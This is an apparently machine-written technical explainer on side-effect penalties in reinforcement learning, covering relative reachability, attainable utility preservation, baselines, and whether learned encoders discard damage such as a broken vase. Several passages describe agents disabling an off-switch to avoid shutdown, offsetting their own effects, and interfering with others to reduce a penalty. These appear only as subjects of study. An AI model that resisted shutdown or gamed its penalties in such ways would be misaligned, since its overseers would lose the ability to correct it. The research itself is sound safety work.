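# Side-effect penalties computed on an agent's learned representation of its world

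## Side effects, penalties and learned representations

In reinforcement learning, a side effect is a change that an agent causes in its surroundings but that its task does not require. An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed its surroundings. Researchers developed the best-known impact penalties in small simulated worlds, where a program can read the exact state. An agent that learns from camera images or text has no access to the exact state. It works from a compressed summary that it has learned, so its designer has to compute the penalty on that summary. If the summary omits the thing the agent damages, the penalty may not reflect the damage.

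### What a reward function leaves out

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If going through the vase is quicker than going around it, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward includes no penalty for breaking it. The designer could add one, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that maximizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

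In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe the same gap by splitting the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is fairly easy to write, because the designer built the agent for that task and has thought about it. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. They argue that a penalty on large changes, which they call an impact regularizer, can stand in for the environment part because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves.

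A side-effect penalty can be a coarse stand-in for harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller pays a penalty for each unit of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, over one that releases only harmless gases. They exclude damage an agent does through mistakes while it is still learning, and consider only side effects that would remain even if the agent were given the best possible policy for the reward as written.

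### Agents, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

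A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with each one shrunk by a further factor of $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a worked example. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps it is worth 0.84. An agent that could save those two steps by walking through a vase would gain about 0.02, which is enough to make it do so if the reward includes nothing else.

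Most of what follows uses two more functions. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are these functions for the best policy. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest $Q^*$ value in each state.

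### The general form of the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that results from the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The deviation measure $d$ turns their difference into a number, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that number weighs against the task. Lindner and colleagues use the same form with slightly different symbols and report that it covers most proposals in the literature.

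The formula doesn't identify which changes the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues rely instead on the balance between the task reward and the penalty, and use making an omelette as an example. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it. With a penalty, a large task reward can outweigh the broken eggs, while the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh the broken vase. This works only if $\beta$ is set correctly, and the useful range can be narrow. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who starts with a high $\beta$ and lowers it in fixed steps may skip that range, going from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

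Besides $\beta$, the designer has to supply a baseline, a deviation measure, estimates of value and a description of the state.

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Amodei and colleagues call this very naive, because the agent would then resist every change in the world, including natural changes and those that other people make. A common alternative is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step. This requires a way to work out what would have happened, and a "no-op" action, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

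The main deviation measures compare what the agent could still do from the actual state with what it could have done from the baseline. Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can get to other states, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares how well it could do at a set of other goals. Both quantities are value functions in the sense above, so the penalty needs value estimates for things other than the task. The agent has to make these estimates from whatever description of the state it has.

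Everything else in the formula therefore depends on the state description. Amodei and colleagues warned at the outset that such penalties may be very sensitive to how the designer represents the state, which could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, whose 2017 proposal for low-impact agents Lindner and colleagues discuss, argued against overly fine-grained features. A program that forecasts demand for an online shop, for example, does better with broad aggregates than with a separate model of each customer. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes the fine details, so a penalty that counts them all pushes the agent towards doing nothing.

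Some compression is therefore desirable if somebody controls what it removes. Lindner and colleagues doubt that the designer will always have that control, since an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to improve its predictions.

### Encoders, latent states and fibers

Krakovna and colleagues avoided this difficulty by running their experiments in gridworlds, grids of squares small enough for a lookup table to hold an entry for every state. They used a perfect model of the environment to determine what would happen if the agent did nothing. They acknowledge that the exact form of their measure isn't tractable in more complex environments, because it requires computing the reachability of every state from every other.

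Outside gridworlds, an agent usually gets observations rather than states. A robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead, and doors in many different places may look the same to it, which *Reinforcement Learning* calls perceptual aliasing. The standard model is the partially observable MDP, in which what happens next still depends on the true state, but the agent has to infer what it can about that state from its past observations and actions. Engineers can design state variables by hand for a particular task, but *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) notes that a deployed system rarely knows their values with certainty.

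So the agent learns its own description of the world. An encoder is a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps an observation or a sequence of observations to a shorter code, called the latent state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines the latent state as a vector of $d$ numbers from which a second network computes actions or values. The second network learns faster and generalizes better from this short code than from raw pixels. According to the survey, a good encoder keeps what the task needs and filters out the rest. In its example of a self-driving car, the encoder would keep the positions and speeds of other vehicles and drop the colour of the buildings.

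The training signal determines which details a learned representation keeps. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, arranges learned models along a spectrum. Models trained to reconstruct every pixel are at one end. Models such as MuZero, a planning system that learns rewards, values and actions for its search without reconstructing what it observed, are much further along. Kim argues that a latent state is better if it preserves what its role requires, not if it simply preserves more information.

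This is sensible engineering advice, but it causes trouble for impact penalties because they give the latent state a second role that its training may never have included. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose between safe actions. How often trained encoders actually lose such variables is an empirical question.

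Researchers have already built side-effect penalties on learned representations. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) took the extra goal in their attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalty from an encoder that reduces a view of 25 by 25 grid cells to a single number.

Some vocabulary makes the problem easier to state. A state abstraction is a mapping that treats several true states as one. If an encoder $\phi$ gives two true states the same latent state, they are merged states. The fiber of a latent state $z$ is the set of all true states that share it:

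$$\phi^{-1}(z) = \{\, s : \phi(s) = z \,\}$$

Writing $\phi(s)$ treats the true state as the encoder's input, which assumes, often wrongly, that the observation shows everything relevant. If a camera points away from the vase, the encoder receives no information about it, and the remedy is a better camera or a longer memory. The less obvious failure occurs when the camera shows the vase clearly but the encoder discards that information. Exact merging is an idealization, since a neural network seldom gives two different images exactly the same code, but codes very close together can have much the same effect on whatever the designer computes from them.

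### The vase corridor

A small example has four squares in a line, numbered 1 to 4, with a vase between squares 2 and 3. A true state consists of the agent's square and the vase's condition, intact or broken, so there are eight, from (1, intact) to (4, broken). The agent starts in (1, intact).

On each step the agent can wait or move to a neighbouring square. Entering square 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, though the rules of movement would let the agent walk back out, which matters when a designer measures what it could still reach. Other moves earn 0, with one exception. The agent can cross between squares 2 and 3, in either direction, carelessly or carefully. A careless crossing breaks the vase for good. A careful crossing leaves the vase as it was and costs 0.1 more, whether or not there is still an intact vase to be careful about. From square 2 the options are these:

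| Action in square 2 | Result if the vase is intact | Result if the vase is broken | Reward in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | (2, intact) | (2, broken) | 0 |
| Step back to square 1 | (1, intact) | (1, broken) | 0 |
| Cross carelessly | (3, broken) | (3, broken) | 0 |
| Cross carefully | (3, intact) | (3, broken) | −0.1 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no penalty, the careless crossing has a $Q^*$ of 0.99 in square 2, since the reward of 1 arrives one step later. The careful crossing has a $Q^*$ of 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, so the agent breaks the vase.

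Suppose we add an impact penalty that is computed on the eight true states and applied once per crossing. Let $D$ be the deviation for the careless crossing minus the deviation for the careful one. The agent crosses carefully whenever $\beta D$ is greater than 0.1. If $D$ is positive, a large enough $\beta$ will save the vase, although a very large one may also keep the agent from moving at all.

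In the last example, the agent's encoder keeps the square and drops the vase, so that $\phi(\text{square}, \text{vase}) = \text{square}$. It maps the eight true states to four latent states, each with a fiber of two true states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. This encoder loses nothing the task requires, because the reward and the next square depend only on the current square and the action. The four codes are therefore enough to predict every reward and to find the quickest way to square 4. This holds because taking care lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the vase is intact. If care lowered the reward only while the vase was intact, training an encoder to predict rewards would favor keeping the vase.

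The latent state is 3 after a crossing from square 2, whether the crossing was careless or careful. Can a penalty computed on these four latent states protect the vase?

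## How the penalties are computed when the true state is known

Knowing how a penalty behaves on the corridor's eight true states helps isolate the encoder's effect. A penalty that fails on those states is itself flawed. If it protects the vase there but not on the four latent states, the encoder is the cause. Most early work on impact penalties gave the agent the true state and concentrated on two design choices, the baseline and the deviation measure.

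### Baselines and the incentives they create

The starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, works when the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, Sushi, to show what can happen otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to walk to a goal square, which it can reach equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the person has eaten, the world no longer matches the starting state, so the baseline penalizes the agent for a difference it didn't cause. The agent can reduce the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

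The inaction baseline removes that incentive. This baseline, written $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

A second conveyor belt, carrying a vase that will break when it reaches the end, shows the drawback. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing its own effects in this way to bring the world closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

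*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline, written $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on the last step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid. The agent is penalized once for each change and is not penalized for waiting.

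On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a moving belt. The vase is still intact on the next step, and when it later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage. An inaction rollout fixes this by using a model of the environment to simulate what happens if the agent does nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the agent is penalized for the difference when it puts the vase down. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later steps, which also captures effects that arrive after any fixed cutoff.

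Even with rollouts, a penalty can give an agent no reason to prevent damage that its earlier actions would cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized for the vase then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. The inaction baseline works better here because it compares the result with a house whose door was never opened.

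Closing the door is also offsetting, but people would want the agent to do it. Victoria Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that she had therefore stopped favouring the stepwise baseline. She now preferred inaction from the start, relying on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. On the vase's conveyor belt, for example, the designer could reward every state in which the vase is intact instead of rewarding the rescue once. Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as unsolved. They doubt that this approach will work in general, because many tasks have no distinct finished state to reward, and because an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

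All the inaction baselines also rest on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. Because the comparison is with a crash, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues point out that starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help, since the agent may have taken over a car that was already moving.

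### Reachability and relative reachability

Several deviation measures start from reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues define for any two states $x$ and $y$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x; y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. In a deterministic world, a state $n$ steps away has reachability $\gamma_r^n$, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is undiscounted and equals the probability of ever getting to $y$, however many steps that takes. Reachability is a value function in the sense of the previous section, for an agent whose only reward is 1 for arriving at $y$.

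The most direct use of it is the unreachability measure, which asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase would receive no larger penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. The measure also gives the agent no reason to prefer a mild irreversible action to a severe one when the task requires one or the other.

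Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline. It is the average loss in reachability over the whole state space $\mathcal{S}$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{\max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big)}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

Taking the maximum with 0 means that the penalty increases when states become harder to reach but does not decrease when other states become easier to reach.

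Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases and nothing else, which has four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 3/4 for breaking both, while unreachability gives 1 in either case. Each breakage halves the set of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - (1/2)^k$, however many vases there are. Each additional broken vase therefore adds less to the penalty, from 0.5 for the first to less than 0.001 for the tenth.

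This happens because the measure counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people value some states much more than others.

### Attainable utility and the general form

Reaching a particular state is only one kind of goal. The attainable utility measure replaces the list of states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary rewards, which can be any reward functions at all:

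$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

$V_r(s)$ is the highest return the agent could get from state $s$ if $r$ were its reward. Krakovna and colleagues treat this measure and relative reachability as two cases of one form, the value-difference measure:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

The index $x$ runs over sources of value, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ determines which differences count. For relative reachability, the sources of value are the states themselves, $w_x$ is $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, and $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$. For attainable utility, they are the auxiliary rewards, $w_x$ is $1/|\mathcal{R}|$, and $f(d) = |d|$. A designer can combine these parts differently, for example by penalizing both increases and decreases in reachability.

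To include delayed effects, the designer replaces each value $V_x(s)$ with its average along an inaction rollout:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $s_t$. In a world where nothing changes unless the agent acts, every term is the same and the average equals $V_x(s_t)$.

### The AUP reward

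Turner and colleagues arrived at attainable utility from a concern about correcting mistakes. A designer who writes the wrong reward can replace it later, but this doesn't help if the agent has already made the right reward unattainable. Designers don't yet know the right reward, so they can't list it among the auxiliary ones. Turner and colleagues hope that an agent's ability to do well at one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to do well at others.

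They write the penalty with Q-values. For an action $a$ in state $s$, with $\varnothing$ standing for the no-op,

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} \big|Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

and the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{AUP}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)} \cdot \text{Penalty}(s, a), \qquad \text{where } \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)$$

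The parameter $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ did before. Because the penalty is a comparison with $\varnothing$, it uses the stepwise baseline. An agent can learn all these Q-values by ordinary trial and error, one set for each auxiliary reward, so this version needs no simulator.

Dividing by Scale makes the penalty independent of the auxiliary rewards' units. It also gives $\lambda$ a natural upper limit of 1. When the agent reaches its goal and the episode ends, it can earn nothing more from any auxiliary reward, so Penalty equals Scale and a task reward of 1 shrinks to $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes. A later version in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides by the number of auxiliary rewards instead.

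Turner and colleagues penalize increases in the agent's attainable return as well as decreases, so that the penalty covers avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then disabling the off-switch raises its attainable return on almost every auxiliary reward, and a measure that counts only decreases would not penalize the agent for doing so. According to Krakovna and colleagues, however, penalizing increases can also get in the way of changes that people want.

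The off-switch also shows why AUP needs rollouts. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent can disable the switch at either of its first two steps. Disabling it at once has a Q-value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 for the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. Waiting has a Q-value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 249, because the Q-value is calculated as if the agent acts optimally from then on, which here means disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. A rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing reveals the full difference.

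### Future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues reaches nearly the same result from a different starting point. It argues that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, such as putting flowers in the vase. The agent therefore gets a bonus for its ability to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state.

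A plain bonus would give the agent a reason to interfere when someone tries to eat sushi, since it can't use eaten sushi in future tasks. To prevent this, the bonus gives credit for a future task only as far as a reference agent, starting from the inaction baseline, could also complete it. If the goal is $n$ steps from the actual state and $n'$ steps from the baseline, the credit in a deterministic world is $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The relative reachability penalty for the same goal is $\max(0, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n)$, which equals $\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The agent can't affect $\gamma^{n'}$, so the bonus and the penalty create the same incentives.

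Krakovna and colleagues prove that this bonus never rewards interference when the world is deterministic. When chance is involved, the agent's behavior should depend on which random events occur. For example, if a person has a 10 percent probability of walking in and knocking over a vase, the agent should let the vase break in exactly those cases and keep it intact in the others. This requires a comparison with what would have happened given the same random events, which is possible in a simulator that reuses its random seed but not in the real world.

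### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action. They trained it for 10,000 episodes per run and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Besides the two conveyor belt worlds, they used one with a box in the agent's way. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't move it again. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the side, where it can still move it.

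In the Box world, whatever the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the longer route, and unreachability failed to. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the starting position, so unreachability gives both routes the maximum penalty.

In Sushi, the baseline mattered more. Relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take the sushi off the belt when used with the starting-state baseline, but not with either inaction baseline. Unreachability avoided this even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always the same. In an AXRP interview, Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld.

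The conveyor belt with the vase gave the most complicated results. Every penalty passed with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability and every value-difference measure that penalized both increases and decreases caused offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability passed if it penalized only decreases. Taking the vase off the belt makes no state permanently unreachable, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset.

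These results show what each design can achieve with favourable tuning. For each penalty and world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance measure that included the side effect. A designer who doesn't know the side effects in advance has no such measure to tune against.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect:

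- In Options, the agent may push a crate into a corner.
- In Damage, it may bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it may disable an off-switch.
- In Offset, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, it may stop a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, or for rescuing the vase in Offset. Causing the side effect took 2 points off a score the agent never saw. There were 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, but "model-free AUP" had no model and relied on the single-step comparison.

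| Agent | Worlds in which it failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise baseline, charges for any change, and rollouts | None |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Offset |
| AUP that charges only for decreases | Correction |
| Model-free AUP | Correction |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Correction, Offset |
| Ordinary Q-learning with no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

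Turner and colleagues don't conclude from the table that auxiliary rewards work better than reachability. Relative reachability failed in the same worlds as the AUP variants that shared its baseline or its rule of penalising only decreases. The researchers expect relative reachability to pass in all five worlds with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for any change, but they didn't test that version.

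More surprisingly, they found that the auxiliary rewards could be random. None of the 30 had anything to do with crates or people, and when they reduced the number, five were enough. They think this supports their view that an agent's ability to pursue one goal correlates with its ability to pursue others.

Both groups worked in tiny worlds and gave their agents the exact state. Turner describes the gridworlds as having dozens of states, deterministic rules and one side effect per level. Besides the simulator, Krakovna and colleagues needed reachability between all pairs of states, which they estimated by updating shortest paths as the agent explored. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. AUP needs only one set of Q-values per auxiliary reward, not values for every pair, but assigning a random reward to every state still requires a list of states. The later AUP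 experiments used an encoder instead.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives an early indication of how much protection is lost when the penalty is approximated. With exact calculations, the agent caused no side effects in the worlds with a vase, a box, or two boxes and two coins, but the exact method ran out of memory on a version with three boxes and three coins. Krakovna and colleagues then had a small neural network estimate the value of each future task by condensing the current state and the goal to five numbers each. With this network, the agent caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode in the three-box world, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty. In the vase world it caused an average of 0.12, so it sometimes broke the vase even though the network received the true state as its input. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, some reviewers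 were initially concerned about the restriction to gridworlds.

### The vase corridor on its true states

The vase corridor is small enough to calculate by hand. It doesn't appear in any of these papers, and the numbers below are an original calculation using their formulas. The agent is in (2, intact) and about to cross. Under the stepwise baseline, the comparison state is also (2, intact), because the agent would stay there if it waited. Rollouts make no difference, because nothing in the corridor changes unless the agent acts.

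From (2, intact), the agent can reach all eight states. It can get to any square with the vase intact by crossing carefully, and to any square with the vase broken by crossing carelessly and walking back if necessary. A careful crossing takes it to (3, intact), from which it can still reach all eight states. A careless crossing takes it to (3, broken), from which it can reach only the four states with a broken vase. Under undiscounted relative reachability, the penalty is therefore 4/8 = 0.5 for the careless crossing and 0 for the careful one.

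For attainable utility, take a single auxiliary reward of 1 per step while the vase is intact, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that leaves the vase alone collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Once the vase is broken, it collects 0. The measure charges 10 for the careless crossing and 0 for the careful one. (The Q-value version charges 9 if the reward depends on the state before the action, since the current step then pays 1 either way.)

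With $D$ as the difference between the two charges, the earlier condition $\beta D > 0.1$ gives the last column of this table.

| Deviation measure | Careless crossing | Careful crossing | $\beta$ that protects the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 1 | 0 | Above 0.1 |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0.5 | 0 | Above 0.2 |
| Relative reachability, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ | 0.495 | 0.005 | Above about 0.204 |
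| Attainable utility, reward for an intact vase | 10 | 0 | Above 0.01 |

Discounted relative reachability slightly penalizes even the careful crossing, because the squares behind the agent are now a step further away. A very large $\beta$ would therefore keep this agent from moving at all. The undiscounted version doesn't penalize steps the agent can retrace, so it puts no such upper limit on $\beta$ here.

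A designer who chooses an auxiliary reward for an intact vase must already have thought of the vase. Suppose the designer instead gives each of the eight states an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, as Turner and colleagues do. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the value of a state be the highest reward the agent can reach from it and keep by staying there. Before the crossing, the value is the highest of all eight rewards. After a careless crossing, it is the highest of the four rewards for states with a broken vase. By symmetry, the highest of the eight is among those four with probability 1/2, in which case the value doesn't change and this auxiliary reward does not detect the breakage.

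If $N$ auxiliary rewards are drawn independently, the probability that they all miss the side effect is $(1/2)^N$, which is 1/32 (about 3 percent) for five rewards and less than one in a billion for 30. A careful crossing leaves all eight states reachable, so it is never penalized.

A penalty that detects the breakage doesn't always prevent it. The expected highest of eight such rewards is 8/9 and of four is 4/5, so the average penalty for breaking the vase is only about 0.089, and $\beta$ typically has to be above roughly 1.1. But a designer who sets $\beta$ high enough can protect the vase with rewards that have nothing to do with vases, as long as they are drawn over states that distinguish an intact vase from a broken one.

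## Which differences a reward-trained representation discards

Whether a learned representation distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one depends on how the designer trained the encoder. If the encoder is trained on the task's reward, the theory of state abstraction describes which differences it can discard without making the agent worse at its task.

### Five conditions for merging states

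*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the known ways of merging states into five types, listed here from finest to coarsest.

| Type | Two states may share a latent state only if they have |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation, or model-irrelevance | The same reward for every action, and the same chance of moving to each group of merged states |
| Equal values under every policy | The same $Q^\pi(s, a)$ for every action and every policy |
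| Equal optimal values | The same $Q^*(s, a)$ for every action |
| Equal best action and value | A best action in common, with the same $Q^*$ value |
| Equal best action | A best action in common |

In symbols, an encoder $\phi$ is a bisimulation if $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$ implies, for every action $a$ and every latent state $z$,

$$r(s_1, a) = r(s_2, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(z)} p(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(z)} p(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

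The second condition requires only that two merged states lead to the same fiber, so it holds even if they lead to different true states that the encoder merges.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) adapts its definition of "finer" from the 2006 paper. Under this definition, encoder A is finer than encoder B if B also merges every pair of states that A merges. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents each type as a yes-or-no test that any merged pair must pass. The test limits which states an encoder may merge but never requires it to merge them, so an encoder that keeps all states apart satisfies all five conditions.

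Coarser types of abstraction give shorter codes but weaker guarantees. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) states that an agent that plans on the merged states still finds an optimal policy under the first four types, but may not under the last. Suppose the best action in each of two rooms is to open a box, which holds a reward of 10 in one room and 1 in the other. An encoder that keeps only the best action may merge the rooms. The agent will still open the box once it is inside either room, but from the hallway it can no longer tell which room to enter.

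Q-learning has similar guarantees for the first three types. When the encoder keeps only the best action and its value, Q-learning may never settle on fixed values, although the actions it ranks highest are still optimal. Coarse codes can cause trouble by breaking the Markov property. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which an encoder merges two states that lead to different places. What happens next depends on how the agent arrived, which the merged state doesn't record.

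Walsh and colleagues also built a small grid world in which a variable called the Counter is, in effect, a vase. The other state variables are the agent's coordinates, X and Y, and a Color. The agent can raise the Counter anywhere, always for a reward of −1. It can also raise the Color, for a negative reward that depends on the current Color. Preserving the optimal values required X, Y and Color, preserving the best action and its value required only X and Y, and preserving the best action alone required only X. All three abstractions dropped the Counter. Judging by the rules given for the Counter, bisimulation would drop it too, because its value affects no reward and no other variable.

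### Intact and broken vases under bisimulation

The same reasoning applies to the vase in the corridor as to the Counter. In every square, each action earns the same reward and leads to the same square whether the vase is intact or broken. The resulting states may differ in the vase's condition, but an encoder that keeps only the square puts them in the same fiber. Even bisimulation, the strictest of the five conditions, therefore allows the encoder to merge every intact state with its broken counterpart.

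One step in the classic ordering is Li and colleagues' claim that states merged by a bisimulation have equal values under every policy. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is false for policies that depend on the discarded detail. For example, a policy might move forward from square 1 and, in square 2, cross carelessly if the vase is intact but wait forever if it is broken. Under this policy, moving forward from (1, intact) is worth $0.99^2$, or about 0.98, and moving forward from (1, broken) is worth 0, even though bisimulation merges the two states.

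The claim does hold for policies that act the same way in merged states, and an agent whose only input is the latent state can follow only such policies. The correction matters when estimating how well another party could do, such as a person who can see the vase. Bisimilar states still have the same optimal values $Q^*$, so the order from bisimulation through optimal values to best actions is unchanged.

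Bisimulation does retain some differences caused by damage. Suppose that when the vase breaks, its shards block the way into square 1, so an agent that tries to step back from square 2 stays where it is. The state (1, broken) therefore cannot occur. The best route is unchanged, because the agent never needs to go back.

Stepping back from square 2 has a $Q^*$ value of $0.99^3 \approx 0.970$ if the vase is intact, because the agent ends up in square 1, and $0.99^2 \approx 0.980$ if the vase is broken, because the agent only loses a step. The optimal values therefore distinguish an intact vase from a broken one when the agent is in square 2, and so does bisimulation.

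Square 3 is where the agent stands just after crossing. Here the two conditions come apart:

| Type of encoder | Original corridor | With shards, square 2 | With shards, square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | May merge | Must separate | Must separate |
| Equal optimal values | May merge | Must separate | May merge |
| Equal best action and value | May merge | May merge | May merge |
| Equal best action | May merge | May merge | May merge |

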